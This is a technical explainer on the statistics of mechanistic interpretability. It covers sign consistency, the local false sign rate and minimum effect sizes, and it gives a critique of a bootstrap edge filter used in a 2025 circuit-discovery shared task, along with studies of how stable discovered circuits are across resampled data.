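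Each p-value has to be valid. The Bonferroni version then holds even if the templates' results are correlated, while versions that use some other combination methods, such as Fisher's, need independence. The tests also have to be one-sided if the claim is about direction. Otherwise a head that raises the output on two templates and lowers it on a third could pass as having the claimed effect on all three.

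*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the same test to check whether one algorithm beats another on at least u of N datasets. The test is harder to use when there are many components. *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* reports that applying a standard multiple-testing correction to these p-values can be extremely conservative, and recommends discarding the large p-values before correcting.

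### The local false sign rate

The local false sign rate also concerns signs, but it applies to the mean effect rather than to the share of trials. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) defines it as the probability of getting an effect's sign wrong if forced to call it positive or negative. In the paper's example, the data give a 95% probability that an effect is negative, 3% that it is exactly zero and 2% that it is positive. The best guess is "negative", so the local false sign rate is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

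The calculation takes an estimate and a standard error for every component. It uses all of them to estimate how true effects are distributed, then combines that distribution with each component's own data. The head with the pooled score of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.188. If the true mean effects of all heads are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 logit, this head's local false sign rate is about 0.03. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 logits, a true effect as large as 0.36 is implausible and the rate rises to about 0.18.

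Stephens assumes that the distribution of true effects has a single peak, usually at zero, and that the estimates have roughly normal errors. He also assumes that components are independent, which he says is harder to relax. Heads tested on the same prompts violate independence, and four large scores out of twenty make the normal approximation doubtful.

With enough data, the local false sign rate for this head would approach zero because its true mean is positive, even though the head lowers the output on 80% of prompts. A low local false sign rate therefore doesn't show that a component acts in the direction of its mean on most prompts.

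### Twenty consistent scores that hardly matter

Suppose another head scores close to +0.001 logits on all 20 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Its sign consistency is 1.0, the interval runs from about 0.0009 to 0.0011, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.000002, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads. The mean and the majority agree, but the effect is small if the clean and corrupted runs differ by 5.0 logits. Closing that gap would take 5,000 such heads, assuming their effects add up.

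No test of whether the effect is zero can exclude this head, and more trials make the problem worse. The t statistic is:

t = √n × mean / standard deviation

Unless the mean is zero, t grows without limit as n increases. A head with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an expected t of about 0.2 after 20 trials and 5 after 10,000. Stephens quotes the statistician John Tukey's remark that two things always differ "in some decimal place". This is reasonable to expect in a transformer, because every head adds something to the residual stream.

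The researcher therefore needs a minimum effect size, δ, below which an effect doesn't count. If the whole interval lies above δ, or below −δ, the mean effect is large enough to matter. If it lies entirely between −δ and δ, the researcher can conclude that the mean effect is negligible, which is a stronger result than failing to detect one. Otherwise the data are inconclusive. The researcher has to choose δ before seeing the scores, preferably as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

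The choice of δ can change the description of the head with mixed signs. With δ = 0.1 logits, or 2% of the gap, the 16 scores of −0.05 count as no effect. The head then has a positive effect on four of 20 prompts, with an exact interval of 6% to 44%, and a negative effect on none. Its mean effect is undecided because the interval for the mean, 0.05 to 0.77, contains 0.1. With δ = 0.02, the same 16 scores count as negative effects.

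Estimating prevalence at a range of thresholds reduces the dependence on a single δ. Ince and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated brain recordings from three populations, which had about the same share of people with a significant effect. In one population, about half the people had effects above a certain high threshold, while in another there was no evidence that anyone did.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) set a minimum effect size in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They estimated how much removing single autoencoder features would change the log-probability of the correct answer, and treated changes of up to 0.001 standard deviations as negligible. The estimated change was negligible in 208 of the 756 combinations of feature and task, or 28%. They designed this exploratory analysis after seeing the aggregate results.

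### How much sign disagreement noise can produce

Mixed signs may mean that a component has two roles, or only that its scores scatter around a small average. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how much the signs would disagree from noise alone.

Guo and colleagues did this calculation for a different disagreement, between two scores for the same feature. The first, the probe coefficient, measures association. It is the slope of a line fitted across prompts to predict the answer's log-probability from the feature's strength. The second, a gradient-based attribution, estimates the effect of changing the feature. They compared the two scores on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

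For the 756 combinations, chosen with a feature-importance method, the two scores had opposite signs in 22% to 36% of cases, depending on the model. Sampling error alone could explain this much disagreement. In a simulated noise-only null, where the true coefficient equals the attribution and the estimated coefficient differs from it only through sampling error, the scores had opposite signs even more often, in 39% to 45% of cases. The attributions were typically only a few per cent of the size of the coefficients, so an error in the coefficient could easily reverse its sign.

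The raw percentages were therefore not evidence of real disagreement. Guo and colleagues looked instead at cases in which both scores differed significantly from zero after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The two scores had opposite signs in 27 of 141 such cases, and in 22 of 80 in a separate set of features chosen for their large coefficients. In that separate set, the signs differed in 10 of 27 cases for Gemma-2-2B and in none of 15 for Gemma-2-9B.

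These counts show that association and intervention can have opposite signs for the same feature, but not whether a feature's effect changes sign between prompts. A feature with a positive attribution on every prompt could still be one of the 27 if its probe coefficient were negative.

The same kind of null works for trials, however. Suppose a head has one true effect and each score differs from it by normally distributed noise. The mean and standard deviation then determine the expected share of negative scores. The ten scores used to introduce the three statistics had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so about two should be negative. Two were, so nothing suggests a second role. The 20 scores here have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.84, so about seven should be negative. Sixteen or more would occur less than once in 10,000 samples, so a single effect with normal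 noise is a poor description of this head.

That result still doesn't establish two roles, because a single role with very skewed effects could produce the same pattern. A property of the prompts that predicts the sign would be better evidence. Suppose the four prompts that score +2.0 are the only four in which the correct name comes first. If the researcher had named that property in advance, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 4,845. If the researcher had searched through 100 properties, the chance of at least one match could be as high as 2%.

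Even if the pattern is confirmed, the head might have one role rather than two. It may raise the output when the correct name comes first and do nothing otherwise, if −0.05 is a typical score for an irrelevant head on these prompts. Patching a few irrelevant heads on the same prompts would show whether −0.05 is unusual. If the head has two roles, the two groups of prompts should have means with opposite signs, both larger in magnitude than the minimum effect size, and the difference should reappear on prompts that the researcher did not use to find it.

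## A bootstrap filter for model connections in a 2025 shared task

A researcher building a circuit has to deal with thousands of edges whose attribution scores may have unstable signs. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to discard such edges, which improved many of their circuits. But the confidence interval they print is much too narrow, so an edge with no effect can easily pass the filter.

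### The benchmark and its two scores

A shared task is a competition in which several teams work on the same problem. This one used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB* to compare methods of finding circuits. Nikankin and colleagues tested three small models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B, on three tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI) uses prompts like the one about John, Mary and the bag.
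- Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) asks for the colour of an object just after the prompt has stated it.
- ARC Easy consists of grade-school science questions.

They ran IOI on all three models, MCQA on Qwen and Gemma, and ARC Easy on Gemma alone, for a total of six settings. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 10,000 training items for IOI, 2,251 for ARC Easy and 110 for MCQA.

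Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) first scores every edge. It averages gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, because a single gradient often approximates activation patching poorly. A positive score means the edge supports the correct answer. A selection method then picks the edges that form the circuit. The baseline is a greedy algorithm that starts at the model's output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked edges that feed into the parts already chosen.

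To test a circuit, the researcher replaces the activations on all edges outside it with their values from a corrupted prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, and the empty circuit has every component replaced. Suppose m is 3.0 for the full model and −2.0 for the empty circuit. A circuit with m = 2.0 then has a faithfulness of 0.8, and one with m = 5.0 has a faithfulness of 1.4. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out edges that lower m.

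Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and define two summary scores:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

CPR measures how well a method's circuits do the task, while CMD measures how far their behavior is from that of the whole model, including the parts that hurt performance. A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.4 would have a CPR of 1.4 and a CMD of 0.4. Raising their faithfulness to 1.6 would increase both scores by 0.2, which is better for CPR but worse for CMD.

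Large circuits dominate both scores because the horizontal axis is the share of edges. With these ten circuit sizes, the circuits that contain at least a fifth of the model's edges account for 85% of the weight.

### How many edges change sign

Researchers usually compute EAP-IG scores once, over the whole training set. Nikankin and colleagues computed them on ten samples of the data and counted the edges whose scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. These made up 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% for Qwen on MCQA. The count excludes edges whose mean score was within 0.000001 of zero.

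These percentages put a rough limit on how many of the counted edges have a true mean effect of zero. If the ten samples were bootstrap resamples of one dataset, they all share that dataset's sampling error, so even an edge with a true mean of zero would get ten matching signs about 2 times in 11. The other 82% of such edges would show mixed signs. If 9.1% of all edges show mixed signs, at most about 11% can have a true mean of zero. For Qwen on MCQA the limit is about 8%. If the samples were separate subsets, almost every edge with a true mean of zero would show mixed signs, and the limits would be slightly lower. Most of the counted edges therefore seem to have a real average effect, though it may be tiny.

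### The filter step by step

The filter works as follows:

1. From a training set of N items, draw N items with replacement. Repeat this to get τ resampled datasets. Nikankin and colleagues settled on τ = 10.
2. Compute every edge's EAP-IG score on each dataset, which gives the edge τ scores.
3. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those τ scores.
4. Form the interval μ ± z × σ / √τ, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.
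5. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, on the side that matches the sign of μ. Use μ as the edge's score when building the circuit.

The resampling unit is a single training item, so the method treats items as independent.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the edges that pass as having consistently signed scores. The signs are consistent across averages over whole resampled datasets, but they can still differ between items. The head that scored +2.0 on four prompts and −0.05 on sixteen would pass easily, because with ten resamples its printed interval would run from roughly 0.25 to 0.47.

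### Why the printed interval is too narrow

Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of scores is correct when the scores come from independent prompts, as in the t interval. But each of the τ scores in the filter is already an average over N items, so their standard deviation σ is already the bootstrap estimate of the pooled score's standard error. Dividing σ by √τ shrinks that estimate a second time.

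The printed interval measures how precisely τ resamples estimate the centre of the bootstrap distribution. More resamples make this estimate more precise, but the centre is the pooled score on the original data, which the researcher can compute exactly without resampling.

Suppose an edge has a pooled score of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.010. A correct 95% interval runs from about −0.010 to 0.030, so the true score could be positive or negative. If the mean of ten resamples is also 0.010, the printed interval runs from 0.004 to 0.016 and excludes zero. With 1,000 resamples it would run from 0.0094 to 0.0106, even though the researcher had tested no new prompts.

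How often would an edge with no effect pass? Nikankin and colleagues do not state the value of their threshold. Zero is the natural choice for a test of sign. With a true mean of zero, the pooled score typically misses zero by about one standard error, and the randomness of ten resamples increases the typical miss to √1.1 = 1.05 standard errors. To pass, μ only has to be about 0.62 standard errors from zero, because 1.96 / √10 = 0.62. Allowing for the fact that σ comes from only ten values, the chance of passing is 57%. For normally distributed pooled scores, other values of τ give:

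| Resamples (τ) | Distance from zero needed to pass, in standard errors | Chance that an edge with no effect passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 57% |
| 15 | 0.51 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 95% |

The intended rate is 5%. A threshold above zero would lower all these chances, but the interval would still shrink as τ grew. In the limit, the filter would keep every edge whose pooled score exceeded the threshold, however noisy that score was.

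The corrected interval leaves out the division and uses the original pooled score as its centre:

s̄ ± z × σ

The filter needs more than ten resamples, because the standard deviation of ten values is imprecise. With τ = 10, an edge with no effect would pass about 8% of the time. With 1,000 resamples and a large training set, the rate would be close to 5%. A researcher can avoid the heavy computation of running EAP-IG 1,000 times by storing the item scores from one pass and resampling those, because the score for a dataset is the average of the scores for its items. For a plain average, the usual standard error, s / √N, gives nearly the same answer without resampling.

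All of this follows from the printed formula, which is the same in the preprint and the workshop proceedings. The code that produced the results may calculate the interval differently.

### What the filter did to the circuits

On the validation data, adding the filter to the greedy algorithm raised CPR in all six settings. It improved CMD in two and worsened it in four:

| Setting | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
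|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen, MCQA | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma, ARC Easy | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The CPR and CMD scores come from different circuits. The algorithm ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which puts helpful edges first, and by the absolute value of those scores for CMD.

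In some settings, the filter worsened CMD by a surprising amount. CMD more than doubled in both settings where Nikankin and colleagues counted the edges with mixed signs, even though those edges were a small minority and a filter with a zero threshold should remove mainly them. A threshold well above zero could explain this, since it would remove many more edges. Or the weak edges may matter jointly, especially in the large circuits that dominate the score.

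Nikankin and colleagues also varied the number of resamples. The CPR scores on the validation data were:

| Setting | τ = 5 | τ = 10 | τ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 3.16 | 3.19 | 3.20 |
| Qwen, IOI | 2.58 | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| Gemma, IOI | 5.69 | 5.61 | 5.47 |
| Qwen, MCQA | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 1.81 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Gemma, ARC Easy | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

With 5 or 15 resamples instead of 10, the filter beat the unfiltered baseline in five of the six settings. It fell just short for Gemma on MCQA at τ = 5 and well short for Qwen on MCQA at τ = 15. Because τ = 10 was chosen partly based on these results, its six wins out of six slightly overstate the method's advantage.

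In a standard bootstrap, τ affects only the precision of the interval, but in the printed formula it also sets how strict the filter is. The table therefore compares three filters of decreasing strictness. A looser filter could explain part of the decline for Qwen on MCQA by letting in more noisy edges, as this task has only 110 training items. It can't explain all of it, because the baseline has no filter and scores 1.24, which is better than the 1.08 at τ = 15. Each column also depends on its own random resamples, and Nikankin and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance.

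For the test data, they combined the filter with integer linear programming, which replaces the greedy algorithm and looks for the connected set of edges with the highest total score within the size limit. The combination beat the greedy baseline on CPR in four of six settings. The largest gain was for Qwen on IOI, from 2.27 to 2.51. CPR fell from 5.62 to 5.45 for Gemma on IOI and from 1.91 to 1.89 for Gemma on ARC Easy.

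The test compares two simultaneous changes with the baseline, so it can't isolate the filter's contribution. The validation results suggest that the filter contributed most of the gain. Integer programming alone beat the greedy algorithm in only two of the six settings, and adding the filter raised CPR in five. For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues dropped the filter from their chosen method and instead reserved a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.

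The organisers of the shared task evaluated a version with all three changes on a private test set. In Arad and colleagues' results, it had a higher CPR than a standard EAP-IG baseline in seven of nine settings. To two decimal places, its CMD was better in three settings, equal in three and worse in three. The worst case was Llama-3.1 8B on MCQA, where its CMD was 0.45 and the baseline's was 0.14.

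### Why an uncalibrated filter can still help

A filter for building circuits only has to remove edges that do more harm than good to the finished circuit, and a researcher can check this directly by measuring the circuit's faithfulness on other data. The filter doesn't need to be calibrated, meaning its false positive rate doesn't have to match the intended rate.

The printed interval contains useful information for this purpose. With a zero threshold and a fixed τ, it compares each edge's score with its noise, as a correct interval does, but the cut-off is about 0.62 standard errors instead of 1.96. The best cut-off for a circuit may well be lower than for a significance test, because discarding a useful edge can do more harm than keeping a useless one. A useless edge that passes also tends to have a small score, so a small circuit will rarely include it. And if few edges have a true mean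 of zero, as the counts of mixed signs suggest for two of the settings, there are few useless edges to keep by mistake.

Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent components may have a regularising effect, meaning that the method fits the peculiarities of its training data less closely. An edge may rank highly because of a few unusual training items and then contribute little on new ones. Removing it frees a place for an edge with a smaller but steadier score. This is a plausible explanation for the gains in CPR, but the experiments don't test it. Comparing the bootstrap filter with one that removes the same number of edges by score size alone would show whether the noise estimate matters.

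Better circuits are also weak evidence about individual edges. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, while faithfulness depends on how the chosen edges work together. Mueller and colleagues found that exact activation patching of each edge did not always produce better circuits than the faster estimates, although they ran it on fewer examples. Nikankin and colleagues found that integer programming achieved much higher total edge scores than the greedy algorithm without making the circuits much more faithful. A rise in CPR therefore supports using the filter to build circuits, but calling a particular edge active still requires the corrected interval and an adjustment for the number of edges tested.

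## Circuits rebuilt from 100 resampled datasets

Nikankin and colleagues resampled their data to decide which edges to keep, then built one circuit from those edges. Méloux and colleagues built a new circuit from every resample, which shows how much the circuit depends on the data. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, scored every edge on each one with EAP-IG and selected a circuit. Circuits for the same model and task often differed considerably.

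The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement (SVA) and Greater-Than. In SVA, the model has to continue "The worker" with a singular verb and "The workers" with a plural one. In Greater-Than, it completes sentences such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", where the next two digits should be above 42. The results cover every combination of model and task except GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.

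### How much edge scores vary between inputs

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much the score of a single edge varies from input to input in GPT-2 small. They used the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the absolute value of their mean:

CV = s / |s̄|

Computing the exact effect of each edge gave a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of around 0.5. Edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, often gave a value above 1. The approximate scores had smaller standard deviations than the exact ones, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

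The CV determines how often a score should have the same sign as the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected share is Φ(1/CV), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The CV also determines how many independent trials a researcher needs to detect that the mean isn't zero. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation is:

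n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × CV² ≈ 7.85 × CV²

| CV | Expected share of trials with the sign of the mean | Trials needed, by the approximation | Trials needed, t-test | Trials needed, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 84% | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| 2 | 69% | 32 | 34 | about 55 |
| 5 | 58% | 196 | 199 | about 320 |

Doubling the CV roughly quadruples the number of trials, so a researcher who replaces exact patching with the fast approximation may need several times as many prompts. The sign test needs more trials than the t-test because it uses only the signs of the scores. These figures are for a single edge, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges. A Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the multiplier from 7.85 to about 32, so an edge with a CV of 5 needs about 800 trials.

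The approximation for the number of trials is unreliable when the CV is small because it treats the standard deviation as known. At a CV of 0.5, for example, it gives two trials, which is too few.

The formula for signs can be inaccurate when the scores aren't normal. It greatly overestimates the agreement for the head that scored +2.0 on four prompts and −0.05 on sixteen. It can also underestimate agreement when the prompts are mixed. For example, an edge that scores 1 on half of all prompts and 0 on the other half has a CV of 1, yet it never scores below zero. Both formulas also assume independent trials.

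A high CV can mean that the edge has a real but variable effect or that it has no effect at all. Distinguishing these cases requires the number of trials, n, because the t statistic equals √n / CV. With 1,000 independent inputs, an edge with a CV of 5 has a t statistic of 6.3, which is strong evidence of a non-zero mean. With ten inputs, the same CV gives a t statistic of only 0.6. Méloux and colleagues describe a component's causal effect as a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property. This is a fair description of the effect on a single input, but the average effect over a large dataset can still be estimated precisely.

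### How much the circuits overlap

To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no edge in common score 0. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have seven distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. For partly overlapping circuits of equal size, the index is lower than the share of each circuit's edges that are also in the other. An overlap of 0.56, for example, means that 72% of each circuit's edges are shared.

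The average overlap between bootstrap circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 when Méloux and colleagues repeated the analysis on freshly generated datasets and 0.799 when they used paraphrased prompts. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. The first column of numbers below is the size of the circuit that EAP-IG found on the original data.

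| Model and task | Edges | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh data | Overlap, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small, SVA | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama, IOI | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama, SVA | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
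| Llama Instruct, IOI | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Llama Instruct, SVA | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on SVA comes from a circuit with a single edge. Since the method requires a path from input to output, that edge must connect them directly. Without this case, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

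The Llama circuits for SVA had fairly high overlap, but their predictions differed from the full model's on about three-quarters of the inputs. A method can therefore repeatedly find nearly the same circuit even when that circuit is a poor match for the model's predictions.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Only the one-edge circuit reaches it under the bootstrap. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, particularly for small circuits. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 only if they share at least 8/9 of their edges, so if they have fewer than nine edges each, they must be identical. The Llama circuits for IOI had seven edges, and replacing one edge in such a circuit gives an overlap with the original of 6/8, or 0.75.

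An overlap of 0.4 can still be far above chance. Two random 20-edge circuits drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would have an average overlap of about 0.0003. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports overlap as a multiple of this kind of baseline. For IOI, the median overlap between circuits from different random seeds was 0.53, 205 times the chance level.

The random baseline can be much closer to the result when circuits take up more of the network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found with different analysis settings and reports an instability of 0.27, against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

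### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

An edge's score can be precise enough to show that the edge is active but too imprecise to show whether it belongs in the circuit. Suppose the last place in a six-edge circuit goes to the higher-scoring of two edges. Their true mean scores are 0.050 and 0.048, and each pooled score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.004. Both true means are at least 12 standard errors from zero, so both edges are almost certain to pass any test of whether they are active. But the weaker edge will outrank the stronger one on 36% of datasets, and two datasets will give the last place to different edges 46% of the time. When that happens, the overlap between the two circuits drops from 1 to 0.71.

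The selection method can also make the circuit change abruptly. Méloux and colleagues started with the 30 edges that had the largest absolute scores and added more, up to 2,000, until a path connected the input to the output. Many of the final circuits had fewer than 30 edges, so the procedure evidently dropped edges that led nowhere. A tiny change in one score can remove an edge that several others depend on, or complete a path sooner and end the search early.

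This can also produce circuits of very different sizes, which limits their possible overlap. On IOI, the default method found seven edges in Llama-3.2-1B, while a simplified scoring method found 448. Their overlap was 0.016, or 7/448, so the large circuit contained every edge of the small one. A second measure, containment, is the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger circuit, and here it is 1. In *Circuit Condensation*, median containment for IOI was 0.93, but median overlap was 0.53. Two circuits with those values would differ mainly in size, with the larger having about 1.7 times as many edges.

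One remedy is to leave borderline components undecided. *Certified Circuits* (2026) estimates how often each component would be selected, includes only those above a threshold, and abstains on the rest instead of filling a fixed number of places. In tests on image models, the resulting circuits were highly stable across random seeds. However, a real but borderline component may never enter the circuit, so researchers can't treat its absence as evidence that it is inactive.

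### Why the bootstrap circuits agreed less than the fresh ones

A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original items, because the chance that N draws all miss a given item is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%. The repeated items add no new information, so it is tempting to blame them for the low overlap. But two bootstrap datasets also have about 40% of the original items in common, which makes their scores more alike. For an average, the two effects cancel:

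- Two bootstrap averages from the same N items differ with a variance of about 2s² / N.
- Two averages from fresh datasets of N items each differ with a variance of 2σ² / N.

Here σ is the population standard deviation, and s estimates it from the sample. Two bootstrap circuits should therefore overlap about as much as two circuits from fresh datasets of the same size and kind, so something else must explain the gap between 0.561 and 0.790.

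The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of data weren't comparable. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues took a dataset from an earlier study and used a separate generator to produce new ones. The average circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 on bootstrap datasets and 0.15 on fresh ones. Resampling doesn't normally quadruple an average error, and the error on the original dataset was already 0.65, so the problem lies in that dataset or in how well the method works on it. This model also had the largest difference in overlap, at 0.39 against 0.86.

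For SVA, the errors on the two kinds of data were similar and the overlaps were closer. Greater-Than fits this pattern less well, since the errors were similar but the overlaps still differed by 0.18 and 0.32. A difference in dataset size could explain this. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that overlap between repeated runs rose consistently with the number of images used to find circuits in a vision model. Comparing circuits from bootstrap resamples of one generated dataset with circuits from other generated datasets of equal size would show whether dataset size is the cause.

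The average for paraphrased prompts isn't directly comparable with the other two either, because it leaves out SVA. On the five combinations that all three analyses include, overlap averaged 0.43 under the bootstrap, 0.75 on fresh data and 0.80 under paraphrase.

### Two sources of variation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, avoided duplicate items by sampling without replacement. They drew four datasets of 1,000 items from about 10,000 per task and compared the six pairs of resulting circuits. They used the same three tasks on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, and analysed each prompt template separately.

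They attribute some of the instability to the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the total change in the activation, which gives equal weight to every step from the corrupted input to the clean one, even steps where the activation barely changes. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each step's gradient by the change in the activation during that step.

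Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1.0 × (2 + 0) / 2 = 1.0. CEAP gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, which is closer to the effect that accumulated over the two steps.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by the size of their true effects, while the EAP-IG formula may not. In their experiments, CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more, with similar faithfulness. The six pairs come from only four datasets, so their standard deviation is a rough guide to the uncertainty.

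Differences between templates are harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 SVA prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they plotted. An edge that matters for only one group will have a high CV over the whole task, even if its score is almost constant within each template.

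This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, but the designs differ. They averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing each circuit, and an average over many prompts can stay much the same while the circuits for individual prompts differ. A researcher who wants to know whether an edge is active throughout a task should therefore report its scores for each template as well as the overall mean.

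Some extreme values are artefacts of division. Wu and colleagues measured each circuit's unfaithfulness on single prompts, which is the distance of its faithfulness f from 1:

U = |1 − f|

On one prompt, U was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 for a larger circuit. Such large values occurred mostly where the full model's output barely changed between the corrupted and clean inputs, which made the denominator of f very small. The absolute difference between the circuit's output and the model's tended to be smaller on those prompts. Normalised patching scores have the same weakness, because a prompt with a small gap between its clean and corrupted runs can produce a very large score. Dividing the mean raw score by the mean gap reduces the influence of such prompts.

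### Different circuits that perform alike

Two circuits with low overlap may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The five conditions were four word-frequency bands and a control set that followed natural word frequencies. For each of five Pythia models, they made three independent draws of the data per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

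The circuits come from ACDC, a method that removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Circuits from different draws of the same band had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Circuits from different bands had average overlaps of 0.763 and 0.366. Changing the band made a small but statistically significant difference in every model, but most of the variation occurred even within a single band.

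In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Across models, circuits from the same band were nevertheless almost interchangeable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another draw from its band, its accuracy was on average 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own draw, depending on the model.

Edges that ACDC selected in only one condition showed little sign of being specialised for that band. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in just one of the three draws. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all five conditions, the accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit.

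A likely reason is redundancy. If two edges can do the same job, ACDC may remove either one, and a small change in the data determines which. The remaining edge may be essential to its circuit but dispensable in the whole model. Whether an edge appears in a single circuit is therefore weak evidence of whether it is reliably active.

The transfer tests could have missed small differences. They had 80% power only for a same-band advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The method did detect larger differences in small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues had trained to use two different rules.

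### Consistent components that aren't specific to the task

A component can also appear in almost every circuit because the model needs it for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks and five models, with 1,000 examples per task. They defined each example's circuit as the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, and each task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They then measured how much of each example's circuit was also in the task's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with single neurons within the MLP blocks.

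| Measure, using EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Attention heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent across examples, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, were in the circuits for all six tasks. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples.

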